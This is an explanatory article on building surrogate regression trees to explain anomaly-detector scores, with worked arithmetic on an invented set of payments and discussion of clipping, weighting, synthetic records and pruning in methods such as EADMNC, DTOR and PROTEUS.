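# Explaining black-box anomaly detectors with surrogate regression trees

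## Detectors, surrogate trees and how a tree splits records

An anomaly detector is a program that scores the records in a data set by how unusual they are. Banks run detectors on payments to find fraud, network operators run them on traffic to find intrusions, and factories run them on sensor readings to spot problems before a machine fails. Most detectors give each record a score without explaining it. A surrogate regression tree is one way to explain the scores. An analyst trains a small decision tree to predict the detector's scores from the input variables, then interprets the tree instead of the detector. The leaves of the tree divide the data into segments, which are groups of records with similar scores. The tests on the path to a leaf describe its segment in a few conditions, such as "foreign payment, made at night".

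*Explanation Method for Anomaly Detection on Mixed Numerical and Categorical Spaces* (López-Riobóo Botana, Eiras-Franco and colleagues, 2022) builds a tree of this kind for an accurate but opaque detector and tests it mainly on network traffic. *Collaborative Streaming Anomaly Detection with Interactive Explanations and Ensemble Consensus* (Risca, Lourenço and colleagues, 2026) takes a related approach in industry, training surrogate rules on the combined scores of four detectors that monitored a Jacquard loom, a machine for weaving patterned textiles.

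### Scores, thresholds and flags

Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*, define an anomaly as an observation that "deviates considerably from some concept of normality". In their formal definition, normal data follow a probability density p(x), and a record x is anomalous when p(x) is at or below some cut-off. This density is usually unknown, so a detector has to estimate it, or a substitute for it, from usually unlabelled data. The anomaly score is then a decreasing function of the density, such as −log p(x), so that records in sparse regions get high scores.

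A score ranks the records, but the user also needs a threshold to decide which ones to flag. The threshold often rests on a guess about how many anomalies there should be. In PyOD, a Python library of detectors, the user sets a "contamination" share, and the software flags that share of the training records, starting with the highest scores (PyOD, *Tabular Detectors*). The number of flagged records can therefore be set in advance rather than discovered from the data. Crupi, Regoli and colleagues (2024), who present a method from the bank Intesa Sanpaolo in *DTOR*, set two of their detectors to flag 5% of the training data and left a third on its default settings, where it flagged about half.

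Scores also contain more information than flags. Crupi and colleagues work with internal auditors, who draw a sample of records for detailed review and can use scores to rank the candidates. This is also a reason to use a regression tree, which predicts a number, rather than a classification tree, which predicts a label and so puts a record just over the threshold in the same class as an extreme one.

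Tools differ in whether a higher or lower score means a more anomalous record. Here higher means more anomalous, as in PyOD. The decision function in the Python library scikit-learn gives negative values to outliers, according to scikit-learn's *Novelty and Outlier Detection*, and both López-Riobóo Botana and colleagues and Crupi and colleagues treat a score *below* the threshold as anomalous. An analyst who trains a tree on scores where lower means more anomalous has to either flip the sign first or read the leaves with the lowest predicted scores as the most anomalous.

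Detectors arrive at the number in different ways:

- An isolation forest cuts the data at random, one variable and one cut-off at a time, and counts the cuts it takes to leave a record on its own; unusual records need fewer.
- A one-class support vector machine learns a boundary around the bulk of the data and treats whatever lies outside as anomalous.
- An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses a record and then rebuilds it, and a badly rebuilt record gets a high score.
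- A density model, such as a mixture of Gaussian distributions, estimates how probable each record is and gives improbable ones a high score.

*Extending Decision Predicate Graphs for Comprehensive Explanation of Isolation Forest* (2025) counts the isolation forest among the most widely used detectors. Although the forest consists of trees, a separate tree is still useful for explaining its scores. The forest's cuts are random and each score is an average of path lengths over all its trees, so no single tree in it explains a score.

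### Global explanations, local explanations and surrogates

A global explanation describes how the detector treats the whole data set, while a local explanation covers one record. An auditor examining a suspicious payment wants a local explanation. A manager who has to approve the detector, or an engineer who suspects that it flags the wrong kind of record, needs a global one. Some systems offer both. *UNAD+* (2026), a framework for detecting unknown network attacks, fits a decision tree to the predictions of one component, a random forest classifier, so that analysts can inspect the general logic. To explain single network flows, it uses LIME, which perturbs a record, measures how the output changes and reports which variables affected it most.

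A surrogate is a second model trained to imitate the first. *Rule Extraction in Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Model Explainability* (Barbado, Corcho and Benjamins, 2019) describes the usual way to build a global surrogate, which is to train a readable model on the same data set with the black box's predictions in place of the real labels. This takes only a few lines of code. In an example in *ReasonX* (2026), a tool for querying explanations, the user trains a neural network, collects its predicted classes and fits a decision tree three levels deep to them. For an anomaly detector, scores replace the classes and a regression tree replaces the classification tree. The analyst needs only the detector's inputs and outputs, not access to its internals.

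A regression tree fitted to anomaly scores can explain a single record or the whole data set, depending on how it is trained. Crupi and colleagues fit a new tree for each record they explain. They add that record to the training data with a much larger weight than the others, so that the tree estimates its score accurately, and then read only the path that the record follows. The local version of *ReasonX* generates random artificial records around the one in question, has the black box classify them, and trains the tree on those alone. The conditions from several local trees may not fit together into one division of the data. A global surrogate tree gives every record equal weight unless the analyst decides otherwise, and its segments cover the data set without overlap.

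(The vocabulary can mislead here. López-Riobóo Botana and colleagues call their global tree "pre hoc", although they train it on the scores of a finished detector. Most of the literature would call that post hoc.)

The alternative to a surrogate is a detector that people can read directly. *AD-MERCS* (2023) is built from trees, and the user can look up which trees and which conditions led to a record being flagged. *An explainable autoencoder integrating regression and classification trees for anomaly detection* replaces the neural network of an ordinary autoencoder with trees, and was among the best performers in a comparison with 12 other methods on 110 data sets. Such results are evidence that a detector can be both accurate and readable. A readable detector also serves as its own explanation, which avoids a persistent weakness of surrogates, that they can differ from the detector they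 explain. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, warn that explanations added after the fact can be misleading or unstable, and can be manipulated. The reasons for using a surrogate are mostly practical. An organisation may be unable to replace its detector because it bought it, validated it at some expense, or runs several detectors and combines their scores.

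Barbado and colleagues caution that a surrogate explains the black box and not the data, because it is trained without true labels. In the loom study, Risca and colleagues checked their four detectors against the known fault episodes by ROC-AUC, the percentage chance that a detector scores a random faulty event above a random normal one, where 50 is equivalent to guessing. The best detector reached 97.71, and the other three scored 45.77, 11.64 and 7.64. A perfect surrogate of the last one would give short, clear conditions for a ranking that is almost reversed. The team instead explained a consensus of all four detectors, which reached 99.46, and the engineers still discarded rules that matched known operating conditions of the machine.

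The conditions in a tree also do not show what caused a score. López-Riobóo Botana and colleagues stress that a surrogate finds correlations between input variables and scores. The detector may have computed a score from some other variable that is correlated with the one in the tree.

### The example: 1,000 payments

The examples throughout use an invented data set of 1,000 payments. A detector has scored each payment from 0 to 1, and the threshold is 0.5. Two yes-or-no variables describe each payment: whether it went abroad and whether the customer made it at night. The data set has no domestic payments at night.

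| Payments | Number | Anomaly score | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic, by day | 500 | 0.10 | no |
| Foreign, by day | 490 | 0.40 | no |
| Foreign, by night | 10 | 0.90 | yes |

All payments within a group have the same score, which never happens in practice but keeps the arithmetic short. The detector flags ten payments, 1% of the total. Anyone looking at the table can see that the rule is to flag payments made at night.

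### How CART chooses a split

The usual algorithm for growing the tree is CART, short for Classification and Regression Trees, which Breiman, Friedman, Olshen and Stone published in 1984. It starts with all the records in one node, the root. For every input variable and every possible cut-off on that variable, it divides the records into those at or below the cut-off and those above it, and computes how much the scores still vary inside the two groups. In the notation of scikit-learn's *Decision Trees*, slightly simplified, it looks for the split with the smallest

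G = (n₁/n) · V₁ + (n₂/n) · V₂

where n is the number of records in the node, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers that go to each side, and V₁ and V₂ are the variances of the scores on each side. (The variance of a group is the average squared distance of its scores from their mean.) The algorithm then treats each of the two groups as a new node and repeats the search, until it reaches a limit on depth or a node has too few records to divide. Each leaf predicts the mean score of the records in it. The same kind of average, taken over all the leaves of a finished tree, is the weighted variance, which López-Riobóo Botana and colleagues use to measure how homogeneous the segments are. Lower is better.

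The 1,000 payments have a mean score of 0.255 and a variance of 0.026475. CART has two candidate splits.

Splitting by country puts 500 domestic payments on one side, all with score 0.10, so their variance is zero. On the other side are 490 payments at 0.40 and 10 at 0.90, with a mean of 0.41 and a variance of 0.0049. That side holds half the records, so

G = 0.5 · 0 + 0.5 · 0.0049 = 0.00245.

Splitting by night puts the ten flagged payments on one side, again with zero variance. The other side mixes 500 payments at 0.10 with 490 at 0.40, which gives a variance of about 0.0225, and

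G = 0.01 · 0 + 0.99 · 0.0225 ≈ 0.0223.

The split by country scores much higher than the split by night. Risca and colleagues grow their rules using a rescaled version of the same criterion, the share of the variance that a split removes, which is 0.91 for country and 0.16 for night. The tree's first split therefore separates two kinds of normal payment, even though the detector flags exactly the payments made at night.

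The reason is easier to see in another form of the formula. The online chapter *Regression Trees* derives a compact expression for the gain from a split, which, per record, comes to

reduction in variance = (n₁/n) · (n₂/n) · (difference between the two means)².

The gain is large when the two sides have very different means and are similar in size. The mean for night payments is 0.65 above that of the rest, while the gap between foreign and domestic payments is 0.31. But the product of the two shares is 0.01 · 0.99 = 0.0099 for night and 0.5 · 0.5 = 0.25 for country, about 25 times as much. The gap for night is about twice as wide, which makes up only about a factor of four when squared. With everything else unchanged, the ten night payments would need a score of about 1.9 for the split by night to come first, but the maximum score is 1.

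Anomalies are rare almost by definition, so the situation in this example is typical. Variance reduction favours splits that divide the bulk of the data.

In the second round, CART looks for a split within each side. The domestic payments all have the same score, so it doesn't split them. Splitting the foreign payments by whether they were made at night separates 490 that score 0.40 from 10 that score 0.90, which reduces the variance within each group to zero. The finished tree has three leaves. The path to the leaf with the flagged payments has two conditions, "foreign" and "night", though "night" alone would have picked out the same ten records.

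A tree that stopped after the first split would have removed 91% of the variance, a good result by the measure that CART uses. But its two segments would have had mean scores of 0.10 and 0.41, both under the threshold of 0.5, so a reader would have found no anomalous segment. An analyst can catch this problem by measuring fidelity, meaning how closely the surrogate reproduces the detector's outputs on a stated set of records, or prevent it by giving the tree a target other than the raw score.

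### Greedy choices and better searches

CART is greedy. At each node it chooses the split that is best at that step, without checking whether a worse split there would allow a better one later. This is reasonable because finding the best possible tree is NP-complete, meaning that no known method solves every case in a reasonable time as the data grow. *Surrogate Graph Partitioning for Spatial Prediction* (2025) attributes the NP-completeness result to Hyafil and Rivest in 1976.

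A greedy search can miss two variables that matter only in combination. Suppose a different set of payments falls into four equal groups, by whether the customer is new and whether the payment is online. New customers paying online and existing customers paying in a shop score 0.1, and the other two groups score 0.9. The variance is 0.16. Splitting by customer type leaves each side with a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.16, so it gains nothing, and neither does splitting by channel. Splitting by one and then the other would reduce the variance to zero. But because neither reduces it as a first split, a greedy search may instead choose an irrelevant variable that reduces the variance slightly by chance.

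Vidal and Ferry call such greedy choices "myopic" and review algorithms that instead search for the best tree of a given size. Several of the studies they cite found that these trees were a few percentage points more accurate on new data than greedy ones. Those studies measured predictive accuracy in general, not how well a tree imitates anomaly scores. The choice of splits still matters for a surrogate, because it has to stay small to be readable and a poor split uses up one of the few it has. As a compromise, one method in their survey, SPLIT, optimises the upper levels of the tree exactly but splits greedily near the leaves, which saves a good deal of time.

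The problem with the 1,000 payments comes from the quantity being minimised, rather than from the greedy search. Weighted variance counts every record equally, while the person reading the tree cares mostly about ten of them. With only one split allowed, the split by country gives the lowest possible weighted variance, so an exact search would return it as well. With two splits allowed, the greedy tree already reaches zero, so a better search could not improve on it.

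### What to decide before training

The Society of Actuaries' *Surrogate Models*, written with insurance pricing in mind, describes three steps for building a surrogate: training the black box, choosing a data set and computing the black box's predictions for it, and training the interpretable model on those predictions. For an anomaly detector, these steps require several decisions, and it helps to take them in order because each constrains the later ones.

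The analyst first decides whether to explain the output of one detector or a combination of several, and writes down the direction of the score and the threshold. The surrogate can learn from the detector's training data or from newer data. The two datasets may contain different anomalies, and either may contain none. Before training the surrogate, the analyst must also set aside some records for testing it.

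The analyst next chooses the target, which may be the raw score, a rank, the flag or a score modified to draw the splits towards the anomalies, and then the input variables and their form. Crupi and colleagues standardised their data for the detectors but fitted the trees to the original values, so that the conditions came out in units an auditor would recognise. Scikit-learn's trees accept only numbers, so a variable such as country needs recoding first. If the hour of the day is coded from 0 to 23, a tree would need two cuts to isolate a night that runs across midnight.

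Limits on growth are applied only after that. The scikit-learn documentation recommends starting with a depth of three and at least five records per leaf. Anyone raising the minimum number of records per leaf should check the data first. In the example, a minimum of 20 would rule out the split by night, because the segment it creates has only ten payments, and the tree would be left with the two segments without anomalies.

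Finally, the analyst decides how faithful the tree must be, on which records and by which measure, before anyone relies on it. It is better to make this decision before seeing the tree, because a short tree with plausible conditions is easy to believe.

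## Choosing what the tree predicts and which records it sees

CART splits the 1,000 payments by country first because that split reduces the variance of the scores the most. An analyst who wants the ten flagged payments to stand out can change the number the tree predicts for each payment or how much each payment counts. Both change the variance calculation but not the detector.

### Four targets for the same payments

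The obvious target is the raw score. The analyst can also use each payment's rank, from 1 for the lowest score to 1,000 for the highest, or its label, which is 1 if the detector flagged the payment and 0 otherwise. The fourth option is to clip the scores so that all clearly normal records get the same value. In the example, the analyst raises every score below 0.40 to 0.40.

| Target | Domestic, day | Foreign, day | Foreign, night | Variance removed by country | Variance removed by night | First split |
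|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.0240 | 0.0042 | country, 5.7 to 1 |
| Rank (ties share the average) | 250.5 | 745.5 | 995.5 | 62,500 | 2,475 | country, 25 to 1 |
| Label | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0099 | night, 99 to 1 |
| Clipped score | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.000025 | 0.002475 | night, 99 to 1 |

The targets have different units, so values can only be compared within a row. With labels or clipped scores as the target, the split by night leaves no variance, so the tree stops after one split.

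Raw scores keep everything the detector reports, but the tree may use its first splits on differences among normal records. How often this happens depends on the detector. In *Regression Tree Based Explanation for Anomaly Detection Algorithm*, López-Riobóo Botana, Eiras-Franco and Alonso-Betanzos (2020) fitted a tree to the scores of email connections on a network, rescaled so that 0 was the most normal and −100 the most anomalous. The average score was −0.73. The first split separated 0.34% of the connections, with a mean of −27.7, from the rest, with a mean of −0.64. Raw scores worked well there because the normal connections had almost identical scores, which left little variance to remove among them. By contrast, the two normal groups of payments are 0.30 apart and together make up 99% of the data.

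The scale of raw scores is also often arbitrary. Detectors that estimate densities can produce extreme values. In one example from López-Riobóo Botana and colleagues, a patient's heart recording has a log-density of about −7,924. A handful of such records could account for nearly all the variance in the scores, and the tree would then describe little else. If the analyst takes logarithms of the scores or applies another nonlinear rescaling, CART may grow a different tree even though every record keeps its flag and rank.

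Ranks solve the scale problem, because they stay the same under any rescaling that preserves the order. They make the problem with the payments worse, though. When a split puts all the higher-ranked records on one side, the mean ranks of the two sides always differ by exactly n/2, where n is the number of records. Both candidate splits in the example are of this kind, so both have a gap of 500. The gain from such a split is

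(n₁/n) · (n₂/n) · (n/2)²,

which depends only on the sizes of the two sides and is largest when they are equal. How far the ten night payments stand out from the rest has dropped out of the formula. A tree fitted to ranks therefore tends to begin by cutting the data near the median score, however extreme the anomalies are.

Labels have the opposite bias. The variance of a set of zeros and ones is p(1 − p), where p is the share of ones, and this is half the Gini impurity that classification trees commonly minimise. A regression tree fitted to labels thus chooses the same splits as an ordinary classification tree. Its leaves are easy to read because each leaf's mean is the share of its records that the detector flagged. However, the tree loses all information about degree. Suppose that five of the night payments went to new recipients and scored 0.98, while the other five scored 0.82. All ten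 have the label 1, so separating them would not reduce the variance. A tree fitted to labels also depends on the threshold used to assign them. If the bank lowered the threshold from 0.5 to 0.35, the detector would flag all 500 foreign payments and the analyst would have to train a new tree. With a tree fitted to scores, the analyst could keep the same tree and compare its predictions with the new threshold.

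Labels are nonetheless a common choice in practice. In *Combining Supervised and Unsupervised Learning for Efficient, Explainable, and Interoperable Anomaly Detection*, Weintraub, Rise and colleagues describe a system that IBM had run in production for more than six months by early 2026. The team trains isolation forests, uses them to label the data, fits decision trees to the labels and turns the paths to anomalous leaves into rules. The application runs these rules in place of the forests, so it needs a yes-or-no answer anyway. Compared with the forests' flags, the rules had an average F1 score of about 77% over five models. F1 combines precision, the share of the rules' flags that match the forest's, with recall, the share of the forest's flags that the rules find. About 87% of the misclassified records had forest scores within 0.05 of the threshold.

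That last figure is consistent with the concern that labels treat borderline and extreme records alike. But it is weak evidence for training on scores instead of labels, because Weintraub and colleagues did not train a regression tree for comparison, and any approximate model will make most of its labelling errors near the threshold.

Like labels, clipped scores remove the differences among normal records, but they keep the differences among flagged ones, so a tree fitted to them could separate the night payments at 0.98 from those at 0.82. The tree no longer shows why foreign daytime payments score higher than domestic ones. A manager who wants to know which kinds of payment are close to being flagged would need a tree fitted to the raw scores.

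The clipping level affects which split comes first. If the analyst raised the lowest scores only to 0.20, the country split would still come first, by about 3 to 1. The night split comes first only when the level is above roughly 0.30, because the remaining gap between the two normal groups is then small enough. The detector's threshold is a safe upper limit, because clipping any higher starts to erase differences among flagged records.

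### The ADMNC detector and its three score ranges

The best-documented use of clipping in a surrogate tree is EADMNC, which López-Riobóo Botana and colleagues published in 2022. It explains ADMNC (Anomaly Detector for Mixed Numerical and Categorical inputs), a detector that Eiras-Franco, Martínez-Rego and colleagues presented in *Large Scale Anomaly Detection in Mixed Numerical and Categorical Input Spaces* (2019).

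ADMNC estimates how probable a record is by factoring the probability into two parts,

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x),

where x stands for the numerical variables and y for the categorical ones. A mixture of Gaussian distributions estimates P(x). A logistic model estimates P(y | x), the probability of the categorical values given the numerical ones. For payments, the first part would judge whether the amount is usual, and the second whether the destination is usual for that amount. A payment can therefore get a low probability because of an odd combination, even if its amount and its destination are both common. Since the logarithm of the product is a sum, the two parts can be trained separately and in parallel.

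Eiras-Franco and colleagues found no significant difference between ADMNC and the other detectors they tested on five small data sets, but ADMNC did better on larger data. On the full KDD99 set of 4.9 million network connections, its area under the ROC curve was 0.9975, compared with 0.8806 for a linear one-class support vector machine, the only competitor that could process that much data.

The team trained ADMNC on normal records only, to imitate situations in which nobody has examples of anomalies. The training data therefore contain no true anomalies for a surrogate tree to describe, only normal records that are less typical than others. An analyst explaining such a detector has to fit the tree to later data that contain some anomalies, or else describe the normal segments and their boundaries.

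In EADMNC a low score means anomalous, the reverse of the convention used here. Two thresholds divide the scores, which run from 0 to 1, into three ranges: anomalous below the first threshold, transitional between the two, and normal above the second, called the normalDataThreshold or NDT. Before fitting the tree, the method gives every record above the NDT the same value. López-Riobóo Botana and colleagues explain that they want to avoid dividing and explaining normal data. Identical targets have no variance, so CART splits the normal records only to separate them from the others. The authors report that the resulting trees keep almost all the normal data in one node. A later pruning step removes splits that improve the tree too little to justify the complexity they add.

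The transition range is useful because it preserves differences among borderline scores, so the tree can show which conditions bring records close to the detector's threshold. Clipping exactly at the threshold would give a record just on the normal side the same score as the most ordinary record in the data.

### Ranks or scores in EADMNC?

It is harder to say exactly what the EADMNC tree predicts. The 2022 paper says in one place that the detector ranks the records by anomaly score and the tree predicts the rankings, but elsewhere it says that the tree approximates the scores. Its results tables report "estimators" between 0 and the NDT. The 2020 version by López-Riobóo Botana and colleagues does not mention ranks or clipping, and the numbers in its published tree show that the tree predicted rescaled scores. The raw scores ran from −21.689 to 4.845, with an anomaly threshold of −4.395.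 Rescaling them linearly to run from −100 to 0 puts the threshold at −34.8, which is the value printed.

The 2022 figures look more like ranks divided by the number of records. If they are, the NDT should be a little above the share of anomalies in the data, because the most anomalous records come first in the order. On most of the data sets that the two papers share, this is the case:

| Data set | Share of anomalies (2019) | NDT (2022) |
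|---|---|---|
| Abalone 11 | 0.346 | 0.346 |
| German Credit | 0.300 | 0.305 |
| Arrhythmia | 0.436 | 0.479 |
| KDD99, email connections | 0.012 | 0.018 |
| KDD99, web connections | 0.007 | 0.010 |
| KDD99, 10% sample | 0.800 | 0.033 |

The 2022 tree most likely predicts normalised ranks, clipped at the NDT. The email connections are the clearest case, because the 2020 paper used them too. If its scores were rescaled linearly from 0 to 1, its anomaly threshold would be about 0.65. The NDT has to be higher than the anomaly threshold, so a value of 0.018 makes little sense for rescaled scores but fits ranks well. The 10% sample in the last row does not fit this reading, and the 2022 paper does not explain how it normalised the values.

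For anyone copying the method, clipping matters more than the choice between ranks and scores. Ranks caused trouble with the payments because they spread the normal records evenly over 99% of the scale. Clipping removes that spread. If the analyst raises the ranks of the domestic payments to the rank of the foreign daytime payments, the night split wins by 99 to 1, as it does with clipped scores. Clipped ranks still don't preserve how far apart the anomalies' scores are.

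The tests also provide limited evidence about rare anomalies, despite the number of data sets, because in several sets a third or more of the records count as anomalies, and in the full KDD99 set 80% do. The email and web connections are closer to the conditions in a bank.

### Giving rare records more weight

The analyst can give the rare records more weight instead of changing the target. Most software accepts a weight for each record, and a weight of 4 has the same effect on the variance as including the record four times.

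In the payments example, the night split comes first only when each night payment counts at least 11 times. At a weight of 4, the country split removes 1.8 times as much variance as the night split, and at 10 it is still slightly ahead.

Weights also distort the numbers in the leaves. Suppose the analyst gives each night payment a weight of 99, so that flagged and unflagged payments have the same total weight, but the tree can split only by country because it has no variable for the time of day. The leaf for foreign payments would then predict a score of 0.73, well over the threshold, although 490 of its 500 payments score 0.40. After using weights to choose the splits, the analyst should recompute the mean and size of every segment from the original records, which here gives the correct mean of 0.41.

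Risca and colleagues use repetition in their system for the Jacquard loom, where the surrogate must learn from a continuous stream of sensor readings. Their surrogate is a set of rules that grows as events arrive. Once a rule has covered enough events, the algorithm adds the best condition to it if the choice passes a statistical test of reliability. The algorithm deletes a rule when its prediction errors change significantly, which can happen when the machine starts to behave differently. A default rule handles events that no other rule covers.

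Anomalies are rare in the stream, so the team adopted an oversampling method called ChebyOS. It keeps a running mean ȳ and standard deviation σ of the target y, and presents each event to the learner K times, where

K = ⌈ |y − ȳ| / σ ⌉,

the distance from the mean in standard deviations, rounded up. The method rests on Chebyshev's inequality, which holds that no more than 1/t² of the values in any distribution can be t or more standard deviations from the mean. Distant values are therefore rare and deserve more repetitions.

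For the payments, the mean is 0.255 and the standard deviation is about 0.163. Both normal groups are less than one standard deviation from the mean, so ChebyOS would present each normal payment once. The night payments are 3.96 standard deviations away, so each would appear four times. A weight of 4 is too small to put the night split first, as calculated above. Under the inequality, a group that makes up 1% of the data can be at most ten standard deviations from the mean, so ChebyOS can repeat that group's records at most ten times.

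The formula also uses the absolute distance from the mean, so it repeats records with unusually low scores as often as those with unusually high ones. The learner would then fit exceptionally normal records more closely. This does no harm when the scores have a long tail only on the anomalous side. If they have long tails on both sides, an analyst could repeat only the records with scores above the mean.

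On the loom's 260,000 events, the surrogate took about 1,600 seconds, longer than any of the four detectors. After the engineers edited its output, two rules remained. Both require an unusually high current. One also requires a fall in voltage, and the other requires distortion in the current without such a fall. Together the rules matched all three fault episodes. This result is encouraging for the system as a whole but shows little about ChebyOS, because Risca and colleagues report no results without it and the engineers helped shape the final rules.

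### Weighting a single record

DTOR, short for Decision Tree Outlier Regressor, gives extra weight only to the record it explains. Crupi and colleagues set that weight to 0.1 × N, where N is the number of training records. For a new night payment with a score of 0.90, this adds the weight of 100 payments to the ten already there. The total of 110 is the same as giving the original ten a weight of 11 each, so CART splits by night first, by a margin of less than 1%. The explanation has one condition, "night", instead of the two from the unweighted tree.

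For a new foreign payment made by day, the same procedure splits by country first and gives "foreign, by day". Each explanation suits its own record, but the two come from different trees.

In *Unraveling Anomalies* (Crupi, Regoli and colleagues, 2024), the explanation for one anomalous bank record was "appraisal time above 47 and proposal flag true", which 0.4% of the records satisfy. A single glass sample received three unrelated explanations from three detectors, partly because the detectors themselves differ: low magnesium with some potassium, low silicon with sodium in a narrow band, and very high potassium with high aluminium. Records classified as normal tended to need more conditions, seven in one case, because an ordinary record is harder to isolate from its neighbours.

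In the full study, Crupi and colleagues compared DTOR with Anchors, a method that searches for a rule under which the black box nearly always gives the same label. DTOR's explanation always held for the record it explained, because every record follows some path through the tree. Anchors produced a valid rule for at most 12% of the records when the detector was an isolation forest or a Gaussian mixture. Crupi and colleagues conclude that DTOR performs at least as well as Anchors, but their results are more mixed for precision, the share of records satisfying a rule that get the same label as the explained record. With the Gaussian mixture, DTOR's average precision was between 0.17 and 0.31 on four of the data sets, while Anchors had between 0.64 and 0.97 on the few records it could explain. Giving a record a heavy weight does not guarantee that its path through the tree also describes other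 anomalies.

### Artificial records labelled by the detector

Weighting or repeating the same few anomalies makes them count more but adds no new information. A surrogate has an advantage over most models here because the analyst still has the detector and can run it on records that never occurred.

*AutoML for Explainable Anomaly Detection (XAD)* (Myrtakis, Tsamardinos and Christophides, 2024) describes PROTEUS, a system that creates synthetic anomalies. For each flagged record, PROTEUS creates up to ten variations by adding a small random number to every variable. It keeps a variation only if the detector flags it too, and otherwise draws another. Ordinary oversampling methods assume, without this check, that a slightly altered anomaly is still an anomaly. The extra examples help most when anomalies are scarce, and one of the test data sets had only ten among 867 records.

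PROTEUS predicts labels, and its final model is a support vector machine, a random forest or a nearest-neighbour classifier restricted to at most ten variables. Its explanation is the list of those variables. On an artificial data set with known relevant variables, it recovered nearly all of them even after many irrelevant ones were added. The same sampling would work for a surrogate tree, which would add cut-offs to the list. It might help to keep the variations that the detector labels normal, which PROTEUS discards, because they show where the detector's boundary runs and a tree has to place its cut-offs there. One could also search for the boundary more systematically.

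The main danger is that artificial records can fall where no real data lie. PROTEUS changes each variable independently, which ignores the relationships between them. If a data set held each payment's amount in both euros and dollars, the two amounts in an artificial record would no longer match. The danger grows with the number of variables, d. PROTEUS standardises the data and uses noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, which moves a record by about 0.1 · √d. That distance is roughly 0.5 with 30 variables and 1.6 with the 257 in its arrhythmia data.

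Running the detector on the artificial records does not filter out the unrealistic ones, because an impossible combination of values is unusual by definition. A good detector is likely to flag it, and PROTEUS will keep it. The surrogate then uses splits on regions where no real record will fall.

The 1,000 payments show how this can happen with yes-or-no variables too. To test the condition "night" on more than ten payments, Anchors would draw payments at random from the data and set the time of each one to night. Half of the payments are domestic, so half of the artificial records would be domestic payments at night, a combination that does not occur in the data. The detector would score these records, but nothing in its training data would support the scores. Crupi and colleagues raise this objection to Anchors and propose a way of measuring precision that alters the records less. It uses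 the real records that satisfy every condition of a rule first, then those that fail only one, and changes only the values that fail. For the rule "foreign and night", it would start with the ten real night payments and then use foreign daytime payments with the time changed to night. It would use domestic payments only if the analyst asked for more than 500 records.

This reduces the problem but does not remove it, because a foreign daytime payment may differ from a night payment in other ways, such as its amount. An analyst who uses artificial records should review a sample with someone who knows the data and measure fidelity only on real records.

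Artificial records can also leak information into that measurement. If a variation of an anomaly is in the training data and the original is among the held-out records, the surrogate will seem to predict a new anomaly when it was trained on nearly the same record. PROTEUS keeps each anomaly and its variations together whenever it splits the data into training and test sets. Myrtakis and colleagues compared estimated and actual performance over 258 combinations of data set, detector and method of selecting variables. The sum of squared errors in the estimates was 0.05 with this grouping and 0.11 without it. The repeated records of ChebyOS need the same precaution, and the simplest way is to set aside the held-out records before creating any copies.

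A second safeguard, a correction for having picked the best of many configurations, had a larger effect. Without it, the error rose from 0.05 to 0.88. An analyst who tries four targets with several weights and keeps the most faithful tree has made the same kind of selection, and needs another set of untouched records to measure how faithful that tree is.

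## Choosing how many segments to keep and how to describe them

With a suitable target, a regression tree will usually separate the flagged records at some point, but it will also keep splitting after extra segments stop being useful. A tree with five levels can have 32 segments, more than most people will read. EADMNC and STAIR, two methods designed for explaining anomaly detectors, address this differently. EADMNC penalizes every condition in the tree by a fixed amount. STAIR searches for the splits that gain the most accuracy for each variable they add, and stops when the tree is accurate enough.

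### The quality measure Q

López-Riobóo Botana and colleagues score a tree with

Q = −(weighted variance) − λ · (description length).

The description length is the number of conditions needed to describe each segment, summed over all segments. The user sets λ, the penalty for each condition. Q is never positive, and values closer to zero are better. A condition is worth including only if it lowers the weighted variance by at least λ.

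Eiras-Franco, Guijarro-Berdiñas and colleagues introduced the measure in *A scalable decision-tree-based method to explain interactions in dyadic data*, where they used it to group people by their reactions to things such as films or news articles. Their version used entropy instead of variance. They compare it to the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria, which also subtract a penalty for complexity from a measure of fit. The size of the penalty in those criteria comes from statistical theory, whereas the user chooses it for Q.

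For the 1,000 payments with λ = 0.001, the possible trees score as follows:

| Tree | Segments | Description length | Weighted variance | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No split | 1 | 0 | 0.0265 | −0.0265 |
| Night only | 2 | 2 | 0.0223 | −0.0243 |
| Country only | 2 | 2 | 0.00245 | −0.00445 |
| Country, then night | 3 | 5 | 0 | −0.005 |

The best tree by this measure splits only by country and has no anomalous segment. Q contains the same weighted variance that CART minimises, so it also gives little weight to ten payments out of 1,000.

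López-Riobóo Botana and colleagues call the description length the "number of variables", but their figures show that it counts path conditions. A full tree with five levels has 32 leaves, each reached through five conditions, for a total of 160. The unpruned tree has 32 leaves in eight of their data sets, and the reported number is 160 for all eight. If they had counted distinct variables on each path, any path that tested a variable twice would have lowered the total. Such repeats must have occurred, since some of these trees were built on abalone data with only eight variables. The smallest pruned trees also fit this count. Their three leaves need one, two and two conditions, and the reported number is always 5.

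### Pruning from the bottom up

EADMNC first grows a full tree with CART, five levels deep, and then removes the splits that are not worth their conditions.

While growing the tree, the method divides each numerical variable into at most 40 bins and considers cut-offs only between bins. This saves time on millions of records but can hide rare anomalies. Spark, the distributed-computing software that runs the method, chooses bins that hold roughly equal numbers of records, about 2.5% of the data each. The tree may therefore have no cut-off that isolates the highest 1% of a variable. An analyst who expects very rare anomalies should use more bins.

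The pruning procedure then works upwards from the leaves. At each node it does the following:

1. If the node is a leaf, leave it as it is.
2. Otherwise, prune the left branch and the right branch by this same procedure.
3. Compute ΔE, the weighted variance of the two sides minus the variance of the node. This is negative if the split helps.
4. Compute ΔNV, the number of conditions the two sides need minus the number the node would need as a leaf.
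5. If −ΔE − λ · ΔNV is zero or less, delete both branches, so that the node becomes a leaf.

Deep splits add more conditions to the description than shallow ones. A leaf at depth d is described by d conditions. Splitting it replaces it with two leaves of d + 1 conditions each, which adds 2(d + 1) − d = d + 2 conditions. The first split in a tree adds two conditions, and a split at the bottom of a five-level tree adds six. The standard pruning method for CART instead applies the same penalty to every leaf, whatever its depth.

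In the payments example, the node to test is the one for foreign payments. Its variance is 0.0049, and splitting it by night reduces this to zero, so ΔE = −0.0049. One condition leads to the node, so the split adds three. With λ = 0.001, the test gives

0.0049 − 0.001 · 3 = 0.0019.

This is positive, so EADMNC keeps the split. But the table above shows that Q is better without it, at −0.00445 instead of −0.005.

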